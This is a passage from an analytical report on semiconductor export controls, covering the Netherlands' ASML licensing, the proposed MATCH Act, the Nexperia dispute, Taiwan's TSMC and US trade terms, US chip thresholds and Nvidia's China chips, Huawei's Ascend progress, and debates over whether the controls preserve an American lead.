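In October 2023 Washington extended its export controls to two less advanced immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories. American export rules normally cover a foreign product only if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of its value. For these machines, BIS lowered that share to zero, but it exempted countries that had their own licence requirement. The Netherlands introduced one in September 2024, and ASML (2024) announced that it would now apply to the Dutch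 government for export licences instead of the American one. This returned the formal decision to the Dutch government, but under a control much like Washington's. Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US* points out that Washington was already blocking these sales to Chinese customers.

The Netherlands added some measuring and inspection equipment to its export controls in April 2025. In late 2026 ASML still needs a Dutch licence to export EUV machines and the listed immersion models, but there is no general ban on DUV sales to China. Answering parliamentary questions, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that officials judge each application on its merits (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026). China accounted for 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and ASML expected that share to fall to about 20% in 2026.

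### The MATCH Act

A bill before Congress would leave the Dutch government much less choice. Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), allied countries that make critical chipmaking equipment would have 150 days to adopt controls with the same practical effect as America's. As a matter of policy, they would have to refuse licences for selling the machines to China or servicing those at listed Chinese facilities. The deadline could be extended once, by up to 90 days. If an ally still had not complied, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself.

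The bill covers foreign products with any American content, and products containing chips presumably made with American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip, so ASML could hardly escape the bill by replacing its American suppliers. The servicing ban would also affect machines that Chinese factories already own, because those machines need regular maintenance and spare parts.

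*Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) quotes Sjoerdsma as saying that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The Dutch parliament has also written to Congress, warning that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect, according to *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026). However, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that on a trip in June to lobby against the bill, Sjoerdsma also signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains.

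The Dutch government cannot easily use ASML's monopoly on EUV machines against the United States. It could threaten to withhold the machines from Intel or TSMC, but ASML would then lose some of its most important customers, and Washington could cut off American parts. Few people would believe the threat, because carrying it out would hurt the Netherlands so much.

ASML could probably absorb the loss of its Chinese business. The research firm Morningstar estimated that the bill threatened €5–7 billion of sales, or 15–21% of ASML's 2025 revenue, but expected the company to redirect most of those sales to other buyers. The greater long-term risk is that Chinese factories buy from Chinese toolmakers instead. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter limits would speed up those toolmakers' work. He has an interest in selling to China, but Farrell and Newman's theory also predicts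 that coercion encourages countries to look for other suppliers. The bill's supporters can reply that Chinese firms are trying to replace ASML's machines anyway, and that those machines help China make advanced chips in the meantime.

Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament that a Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign organisations that help to enforce another country's extraterritorial laws. If the MATCH Act passed, ASML could therefore face American penalties for servicing a machine in China and Chinese penalties for refusing to service it.

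In early December 2026, it was still unclear whether the bill would pass. Its supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called it too broad and said it might be delayed until the following year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Dutch lobbying and objections from the European Commission may have helped to slow the bill. The Commission's involvement gives the Dutch case more weight than it would have alone.

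### Nexperia and Chinese retaliation

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips for cars and consumer electronics. In September 2025 the Dutch government took the power to block major decisions at the company because it feared that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production to China. A Dutch court then suspended Zhang. The United States had just extended its restrictions on Wingtech to the firm's subsidiaries, but the Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

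China responded by requiring an export licence for every Nexperia product. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government described this as a licence requirement and not a ban, as it does its own controls on ASML. The requirement still put production lines in Europe at risk of stopping. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, after China began allowing some exports.

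ASML's monopoly did not protect the Netherlands, because China retaliated through a different product, Nexperia's chips. Nexperia had competitors, but carmakers need time to test and approve a new supplier's chips, so even a temporary shortage was costly. Much of the damage fell on car companies outside the Netherlands, which gave Beijing additional leverage because the Dutch government had to answer to its neighbours as well as its own firms.

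The retaliation did not restore Wingtech's control, and the dispute has split the company. Nexperia's Chinese unit has found other sources of wafers and resumed work in Dongguan. In September 2026 a Chinese court froze 2.1 billion yuan (about $300 million) of Nexperia's assets in China, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle*. Two months later Nexperia sued Wingtech for $2 billion and won an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU, as Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports. Wingtech rejects the claim. The Netherlands kept Wingtech from controlling the Dutch part of the business, but lost the integrated supply chain that had made Nexperia useful to European industry.

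### TSMC and the "silicon shield"

TSMC earned about 70% of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking in 2025, and its share is much higher for the most advanced processes. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips, but neither could quickly replace TSMC for a customer such as Nvidia. A chip design must be adapted to a particular factory's process, and TSMC has spent years raising the proportion of usable chips on each wafer.

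Taiwan also faces a military threat from China, which claims the island and has not ruled out force. In 2001 the journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" for the idea that chipmaking helps protect Taiwan. Under this theory, China would hesitate to attack because a war would cut off chips that its own industry uses. The United States would also have a strong reason to defend Taiwan, because the largest American technology companies depend on TSMC.

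The argument that Taiwan's chipmaking deters China from invading has become weaker. American rules already prevent TSMC from making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so Beijing has less to lose in this part of the market. It would still lose many other chips, including those in the electronics that Chinese factories assemble for export, but a government that saw unification as essential to national survival might accept that loss. Peace so far is poor evidence that chipmaking protects Taiwan, because the difficulty of an invasion and the risk of war with America could explain it equally well.

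American dependence on TSMC gives Washington a reason both to protect Taiwan and to move production elsewhere. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has no treaty obligation to defend it. If American companies could get all their chips in Arizona, Taiwan would lose one argument for American help in a crisis.

Taiwan therefore limits what TSMC may move abroad. Officials at first required foreign plants to use processes at least one generation behind the newest in Taiwan (the N-1 policy). In late 2025 they described the required gap as two generations (N-2). According to the World Economic Forum article, TSMC's Arizona site will be a generation behind Taiwan by the time all its factories are running. Some of that gap would exist even without a legal limit, because TSMC develops new processes in Taiwan and its most experienced engineers are there.

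### Taiwan's trade arrangement with Washington

In January 2026, the US Commerce Department announced the main terms of a trade and investment arrangement with Taiwan. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan would provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment. In return, the United States would cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and exempt chipmakers that build in America from future chip tariffs.

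The exemption depends on how much capacity a company builds in the United States. During construction, the company may import 2.5 times the planned capacity of its American plant without paying the chip tariff. After completion, the limit falls to 1.5 times. A company building a plant for 100,000 wafers a year could import 250,000 wafers a year at first and 150,000 later. The lower limit gives companies a reason to keep starting new projects.

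These terms reflect bargaining power on both sides. A full tariff on TSMC's chips would raise costs for American companies that have no other supplier, so Washington had good reason to grant an exemption. But Taiwan got the exemption only by promising to reduce the American dependence that made Taiwan valuable, and the arrangement does not guarantee military protection.

Taiwan has also had trouble turning the promises into firm rules. In June 2026 its vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, was still asking Washington to settle the import quotas and a list of exemptions before introducing the chip tariffs, according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). She wanted the tariffs to come as late as possible.

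The general tariff also changed after the US Supreme Court struck down its original legal basis in February. Washington replaced it with a temporary 10% tariff under the Trade Act of 1974, and when that expired in July, it used another section of the same act to put a 10% duty on certain Taiwanese goods. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026) reports that this rate was not final either, because it depended on an investigation into alleged excess capacity in Taiwanese manufacturing. In September, the Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026) reported that Lutnick expected Taiwan to announce a further $20–30 billion of investment. Taiwan carries more of the risk that the other side will change its mind, because a factory takes years to build and is hard to move, while Washington can revise a tariff within months.

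### How much leverage comes from specialising

The World Economic Forum article makes the best case for specialisation. It argues that middle powers should aim to become indispensable at one step because they cannot catch up at every step. The Netherlands does not train frontier models or make leading chips, yet it has more influence over AI than many countries with larger industrial programmes. China has spent some $150 billion, partly on trying to replicate Dutch lithography, and still has no equivalent. A newcomer that reaches today's standard will still be behind, because the leader will have improved its technology in the meantime.

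The article is convincing about how long a monopoly can last, but less so about who gets to use it. It credits ASML's position with "effective veto power", but the Netherlands shares that veto with the United States, which can block a sale that the Dutch would allow. Taiwan is similarly constrained because its factories need American design software and equipment, most of TSMC's revenue comes from American customers, and the island relies on American weapons.

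The Netherlands is safer than Taiwan because it belongs to NATO and can call on the European Union in a trade dispute. It can oppose the MATCH Act loudly without putting its defence at immediate risk. A sudden stop in Taiwan's step of chipmaking would cause much greater disruption, since existing EUV machines would keep working for some time after ASML stopped delivering new ones, while a halt at TSMC would cut off new AI chips within months. But Taiwan can hardly use this power against the United States, which it expects to help defend it.

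South Korea's position in high-bandwidth memory is weaker than Taiwan's or the Netherlands' position in its own step, because the American firm Micron makes the same product. Nvidia could not replace SK Hynix and Samsung quickly, but the United States has a domestic supplier to build up. Both Korean firms also own large factories in China that need foreign equipment. The MATCH Act's countrywide ban would exempt existing plants in China whose owners are headquartered outside the countries the bill targets. This exemption would protect the Korean plants, and it suggests that Congress considers an ally's interests when a ban would also disrupt the supply of memory.

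Other countries should be cautious about copying these examples. ASML needed decades to reach its position, and most of the specialities that the World Economic Forum article recommends, such as the Gulf states' cheap energy, Vietnam's manufacturing and Singapore's regional language models, would not create a chokepoint. These can bring in investment or improve public services, but a buyer can find another site for a data centre far more easily than another source of EUV machines. A speciality gives a state leverage only if replacing it takes longer than the state can hold out against retaliation. The Nexperia dispute suggests that a state may be able to hold out for only weeks if the other side controls something that factories need every day.

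Control over one step of chipmaking is also a poor way to set AI safety rules. ASML sells to chip factories, which are several steps away from the companies that train models, and Dutch licences deal with military and other unwanted uses of the technology. The Netherlands could refuse a machine to a factory, but it would struggle to make the AI companies that use the factory's chips test their models.

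The licensing rules offer a precedent for accepting another country's controls. Washington gave up its own licence requirement for two ASML models once the Netherlands had one, and the MATCH Act would let the Commerce Department lift American controls if an ally's had the same practical effect. This resembles mutual recognition, except that only Washington judges whether the controls match. If Washington decided that an ally had materially weakened its controls, it would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days. Governments could use a similar test for AI safety work, but a country that accepts it under threat has little reason to trust the other side's judgement.

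## United States chip controls on China and China's response

American pressure on the Netherlands and Taiwan is part of a wider effort to limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The United States has revised its rules on chip sales to China repeatedly since October 2022. Some revisions closed loopholes that Nvidia had used to design chips for the Chinese market, while others loosened the limits after trade talks or lobbying. China has responded by developing its own chips, limiting purchases of American ones and restricting exports that other countries' industries need.

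### The first thresholds and the 2023 revision

BIS issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. A chip bound for China needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure almost identical to today's TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of connected chips, so slow connections make a cluster less useful. The rule also limited how far Americans could help certain Chinese factories develop or make chips, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). BIS's stated aim was to stop China from using large AI systems to develop weapons.

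Nvidia's A100 only just met both tests, with a score of 4,992 and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but communicated at 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. BIS concluded that chips like this were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones. In October 2023 it dropped the communication test and used three criteria instead: a chip's total processing power, processing power relative to its area, and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres.

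An H100's TPP of about 15,800 is its speed on 16-bit numbers, 989 trillion operations per second, multiplied by 16. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same score. When the results differ between number formats, BIS uses the highest, so a designer can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed for a different format. To get an H100 below 4,800, Nvidia would have to cut its 16-bit speed to less than 300 trillion operations per second, under a third of the original.

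A buyer could get round a single threshold by using a larger number of weaker chips. CSET suggests that officials wanted to lower the limit to 1,600 for this reason, but that would also have caught gaming chips and discontinued products. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Newer chips usually do more work in the same area. For data-centre chips going to China, the 2023 rule created three groups:

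| TPP and performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of at least 1,600 with density of at least 5.92 | Full licence, which BIS would usually refuse |
| TPP of 2,400–4,800 with density of 1.6–5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with density of 3.2–5.92 | Expedited licence |
| Anything lower | No licence under these thresholds |

### How Nvidia designed the H20

Nvidia made the H20 from the same basic silicon as the H100, with an area of about 814 square millimetres. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368 and its density is 2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9. Both figures are just low enough to avoid needing even the expedited licence. The research firm SemiAnalysis noted at the time how exactly Nvidia's new chips for China fitted the limits.

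The H20 has 41% fewer cores than the top H100, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 85% lower, so Nvidia must also have slowed the remaining cores to about a quarter of their original speed.

This made the H20 a poor chip for training but a good one for inference. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new word or part of a word, and it often spends more time reading than calculating. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes per second and the H100 about 3,350, so reading a 70-gigabyte model once takes at least 17.5 milliseconds on the H20 and 21 on the H100. SemiAnalysis found one of the chips made for the Chinese market over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. Tom's Hardware describes the H20 as 3.3 to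 6.7 times slower than the H100 in AI work, but the higher figure is the ratio of the two chips' TPP. TPP does not include memory speed, so it is a much better guide to training than to inference.

Under the 2023 rule, foundries also had to investigate Chinese-designed chips that had more than 50 billion transistors and used high-bandwidth memory. A foundry can't easily work out a chip's TPP from the design files, so it mostly has to trust its customer. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found silicon from TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had apparently made the silicon for another Chinese company, and it stopped supplying that company.

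### Memory, equipment and gallium

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, because Chinese designers could otherwise have combined foreign memory with processors made in China. The rule covers memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area. A modern stack moves about 800 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, so the rule covers practically everything an AI chip designer would want. It applied only to memory sold separately, so Nvidia could still sell the H20 with its memory attached.

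BIS also added 24 types of chipmaking equipment to its controls and put 140 more organisations on its list of restricted buyers. The equipment controls take effect more slowly than a ban on chips because Chinese factories already have machines, but they limit how many chips China can make in later years. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) argues for stricter controls on the same grounds, quoting the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, as saying that China cannot make its own chips without these tools.

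The day after the December 2024 rule, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, which are used in chips and military electronics. The ban escalated controls from a year earlier, when China had only required export licences for these metals. American buyers could still look for supplies elsewhere, although China produces nearly all primary gallium.

### The H20 ban and rare-earth magnets

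Rare earths gave China much more leverage. In April 2025, after President Donald Trump announced new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. The magnets go into electric motors, including many small ones in ordinary cars. China granted licences slowly, and some carmakers in America, Europe and Japan paused production within about two months.

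That same April, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The order referred to the chip's memory and communication speeds, not its TPP, and cited the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. The think tank IFP argued for blocking the H20 because inference had become central to improving models as well as running them. Developers use inference, for instance, to generate training data and to let a model work longer on a hard problem.

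In May the United States also restricted sales of chip-design software to China. Negotiators met in London in June, and China promised to speed up its magnet licences. The United States lifted the software restriction in early July. Less than two weeks later, Nvidia announced it could sell the H20 to China again. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had included the chip in the deal over magnets. He also argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China.

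Lutnick's account is good evidence that China used its control over the supply of rare-earth magnets to get chip controls relaxed. It is less clear how much the magnets mattered, because Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the change. Either way, the reversal made it harder for Washington to present the H20 ban as a security measure it would not trade away.

China then discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors", which could let an outsider track or disable a chip. By December regulators had banned imports of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip, the RTX 6000D, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). IFP judged that the real aim was to promote Chinese alternatives.

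The two governments repeated the exchange that autumn. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on listed companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries, including Wingtech's. China responded in October with far broader rare-earth rules. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a product if certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value, which is $30 for a $30,000 server. China would individually review applications connected with advanced chips or with AI that had potential military uses. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, and each side suspended its new rule for a year. China kept the April licensing system and the leverage it provided.

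### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

In November 2025 Trump decided against selling China a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip. In December he approved the older but still powerful H200, on condition that the government received 25% of the sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) links the change to the summit with Xi and to months of lobbying by Huang. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, instead explained it in a statement by saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

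BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The manufacturers' figures show where those limits fall:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
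| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP and differ only in the memory figure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included that figure in its limits, which partly corrected the weakness that had made the H20 so useful. The limits are also just above the specifications of AMD's chip, which suggests that officials started with the products they wanted to allow. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) covers only chips already on sale in the United States on the day of publication, so Nvidia can't use this route for a new chip designed to fit just under the limits.

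An exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. For a chip such as Nvidia's H200, shipments to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places.

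The chips also have to pass through the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but BIS still reviews licence applications for exports from abroad with a presumption of denial. Once a batch reaches the United States, an independent laboratory tests a sample to confirm its performance, and the government collects a 25% tariff. Nvidia can then ship the chips to China. The government probably charges the tariff when the chips enter the country because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

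None of these conditions concerns the safety of the models a buyer trains. BIS was already asking for detailed information about customers, so it could also have asked for a published safety framework or outside testing. Instead, it used its leverage to protect American supply and keep track of users. A Chinese lab that met the conditions would have no additional reason to adopt American safety practices.

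### What China has bought

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) shows how BIS used its new discretion. Companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, or about 26%. The licences covered December 2025 to May 2026.

Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). These four companies account for 31% of the approved chips, and all are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the Pentagon added some recipients only after BIS had approved their licences. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application, but Nvidia's applications included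 two firms that Mast suspects are fronts for smugglers. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, saw the figures as evidence that the process was working because BIS had approved only about one chip in four.

Approvals are a poor measure of what China received. According to the records from May, the shipments had been approved but not sent. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia then earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the three months to 25 October.

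Beijing was holding back purchases. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was already saying in January that China was rejecting the H200. AsiaOne reports that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue of $2.4 billion, which would come to only $4,000 a chip, because an H200 costs several times that. Nvidia may not yet have counted all of these chips as sales, or the estimate may be too high.

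On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping the H200 to China. She gave no reason. The licensing policy remains in force, so as of early December American companies can still apply to sell the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips there. Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin, remain off limits. Data-centre chips below the 2023 thresholds generally need no licence, unless the buyer is on a restricted list or BIS has specifically required one for that chip, as it did for the H20. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, as Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports.

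Congress could tighten the policy further. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would require licences for certain chips by law, Roll Call (2026) reported. The bill would make it harder for a president to relax the controls in a trade deal.

### Huawei's Ascend chips and the Horinger data centre

China's main replacement for Nvidia's chips is Huawei's Ascend series. IFP estimated in December 2025 that Nvidia's H200 had 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the best Ascend chip, the 910C. This puts the 910C's total processing performance (TPP) at about 12,000, well above the 4,800 threshold for US export restrictions. Huawei can therefore design a powerful chip, but its software was less reliable than Nvidia's, especially in large clusters, and its manufacturing partners could not make enough chips or memory.

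The newer Ascend 950 comes in two versions, of which the 950DT is for training and generating text. Huawei's 2025 roadmap gives the 950 a speed of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is only 8,000. The main improvements are in memory, which Huawei now designs itself, and in support for the shorter number formats that newer models use. Huawei also connects unusually large numbers of chips into single systems. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes a cluster of 15,488 chips with optical connections and reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home. For now, a country that wants to avoid American suppliers has little chance of buying large numbers of chips from Huawei.

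Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare the companies by multiplying the performance of each chip by the number produced. By this measure, Nvidia produces about 25 times as much compute as Huawei. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve greatly by 2030, but think export controls will keep it from catching up, because it needs better manufacturing as well as better designs. Huawei brought forward parts of its roadmap in September 2026, so forecasts several years ahead are uncertain.

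The research group Epoch AI, which published this comparison, also studied Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to identify the buildings and estimate their capacity. They conclude that the site can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment and has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

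The Horinger estimate is indirect because outsiders cannot count Huawei's chips from satellite images. It also compares individual sites, and a country with a smaller flagship site could have more computing power in other places. Still, the estimate fits the production figures, and a shortage of buildings or electricity does not seem to explain the gap. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 facilities and put China's total data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. By this measure, which includes ordinary data centres, China has more than two-fifths of US capacity, but Huawei produces only about 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia.

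DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reported in December 2026. This is better evidence of the chips' practical usefulness than a benchmark result, because paying customers would notice failures. However, the statement concerns inference with one of DeepSeek's smaller models, and does not show that the company could train its next large model on Huawei chips.

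DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). If the chips match Huawei's roadmap, they would have about as much processing power as 81,000 H100s (160,000 × 8,000 / 15,800). That would be a serious training cluster, but this reported plan is weaker evidence than chips already in use would be.

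### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, software agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models on computers abroad. Foreign customers could still use the models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and one aim was to prevent misuse.

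Technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt. The exemption would cover the published Qwen models that the governments of Egypt, Singapore and Thailand use in their national projects. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure, so future Qwen models might need a form of approval that earlier ones did not.

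The draft is less restrictive than the American chip rules in one respect, because it does not regulate remote use. But remote use keeps control in China, where the developer or the government can end the service. Running the model on its own machines is safer for a foreign government, and the draft would regulate that option. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must already register the listed technologies in advance, even though the list awaits final approval.

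The misuse clause could link the draft to safety. An authority reviewing a model before export could check whether it helps users carry out cyberattacks, and a foreign regulator might find the results useful. But the proposal currently has no agreed tests or procedure for sharing results, so foreign governments are more likely to see it as another possible restriction on supply.

### Smuggled chips and the gap between models

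The controls reduce China's supply of Nvidia chips by less than the official figures suggest, because some chips reach China illegally. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer the total from reported cases and market evidence. Chinese companies also legally rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that this rented capacity equals about 1 million H100s in 2026, which would make renting a much larger gap in the controls than smuggling.

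Chinese models are closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the leading Chinese models had trailed the American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. It measured how long Chinese developers took to match each American score on an index that combines many benchmarks. In the cyberattack tests of July 2026, however, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed American models. Comparing released models can also understate the gap, because the leading American labs hold back some of their strongest systems.

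A gap of a few months does not mean that the chip controls have failed. According to IFP, Chinese developers have trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips, including ones they bought before the rules changed. They can also save compute through better algorithms and through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. A lab with little compute can follow a leader this way, but may find it much harder to get ahead or to serve hundreds of millions of users. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a CNBC report that tighter access to chips, together with efforts to limit distillation, could widen the gap through 2027. One of the Chinese analysts quoted in the article agrees that the gap could last for some time.

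### Do the controls preserve a lead or speed up substitution?

Huang argued for years that American companies should not give up the Chinese market. In April 2026 he told an interviewer that conceding it would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia stood to gain from sales, but the argument does not depend on its motives. If Chinese programmers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei has fewer users to report faults and improve its tools. Sales to China also pay for Nvidia's research. A ban gives Huawei a protected market of customers who would have preferred an American chip.

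McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. IFP adds that American chips would not displace Chinese ones while China has a shortage. For example, if Chinese companies want 100 units of compute and domestic factories can make only 20, companies that import 50 would still buy all 20 domestic units, for a total of 70. Imports would reduce domestic sales only if imports and domestic production together exceeded 100. If domestic production grew to 80, the same 50 imported units would leave 30 Chinese units unsold. IFP's argument is therefore convincing for 2026, when it expected China to produce only 1–2% as much AI compute as the United States, but it will weaken if Chinese production catches up with demand.

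IFP also estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much compute from chips made in 2026 as China would. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7, depending on Chinese demand and on how well American companies used the newest chips' fastest number format. These forecasts rest on assumptions about production and spending, and actual sales were far below the unlimited scenario. BIS approved about 880,000 chips, but Beijing let in relatively few, so China's import policy appears to have protected the American lead in 2026 more than the BIS licences did.

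The same policy is a problem for Huang's argument that American sales could slow China's effort to replace Nvidia. Washington allowed sales of the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 in January 2026, but both times Chinese regulators restricted imports even though Chinese companies wanted the chips. This gave American sales little chance to slow substitution. The controls may still have encouraged it, however. Beijing had seen Washington cut off Huawei, then ban the H20 and reverse the ban three months later. By 2025 it had good reason to regard any American supply as temporary, as Farrell and Newman's theory would predict.

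There is strong evidence for a short-run American advantage, including Huawei's low output, the size of the Horinger site and the number of Nvidia chips that Chinese companies still try to buy, rent or smuggle. The evidence that Chinese chips will replace American ones in the long run is more mixed. Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology research institute, told the Global Times that Huawei and Cambricon chips could already handle many inference tasks, and the analyst Ma Jihua thought a long halt in H200 shipments would speed up the move to them. DeepSeek's use of the Ascend 950 supports the claim about inference. The paper also reports that SMIC's monthly capacity rose by about 10% in a year, to 1.12 million wafers, but this figure combines simple and advanced chips, so it is a poor measure of capacity for AI chips.

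Progress in advanced manufacturing, especially a Chinese EUV machine fit for daily factory use, would be better evidence of long-run substitution. One Chinese analyst whom Tao interviewed says the most advanced lithography machines are the remaining bottleneck. If that is right, the equipment controls do more to preserve the American lead over the next decade than any decision about the H200, which mainly changes how much compute China has in the next few years.

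China could soon run most of its everyday AI services on domestic chips and still need Nvidia's to train its strongest models. The United States would then lose much of its power to disrupt Chinese businesses, but keep some influence over the few labs working near the frontier. Those labs' safety practices matter most to other countries, so Washington could still offer them chips in return for testing or disclosure. The offer would become less attractive each year as Huawei's chips improved, and it would work only if Beijing believed that Washington would keep supplying the chips after the next trade dispute.

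## Licensing chips for third countries, from the 2025 Diffusion Rule to the November 2026 rule

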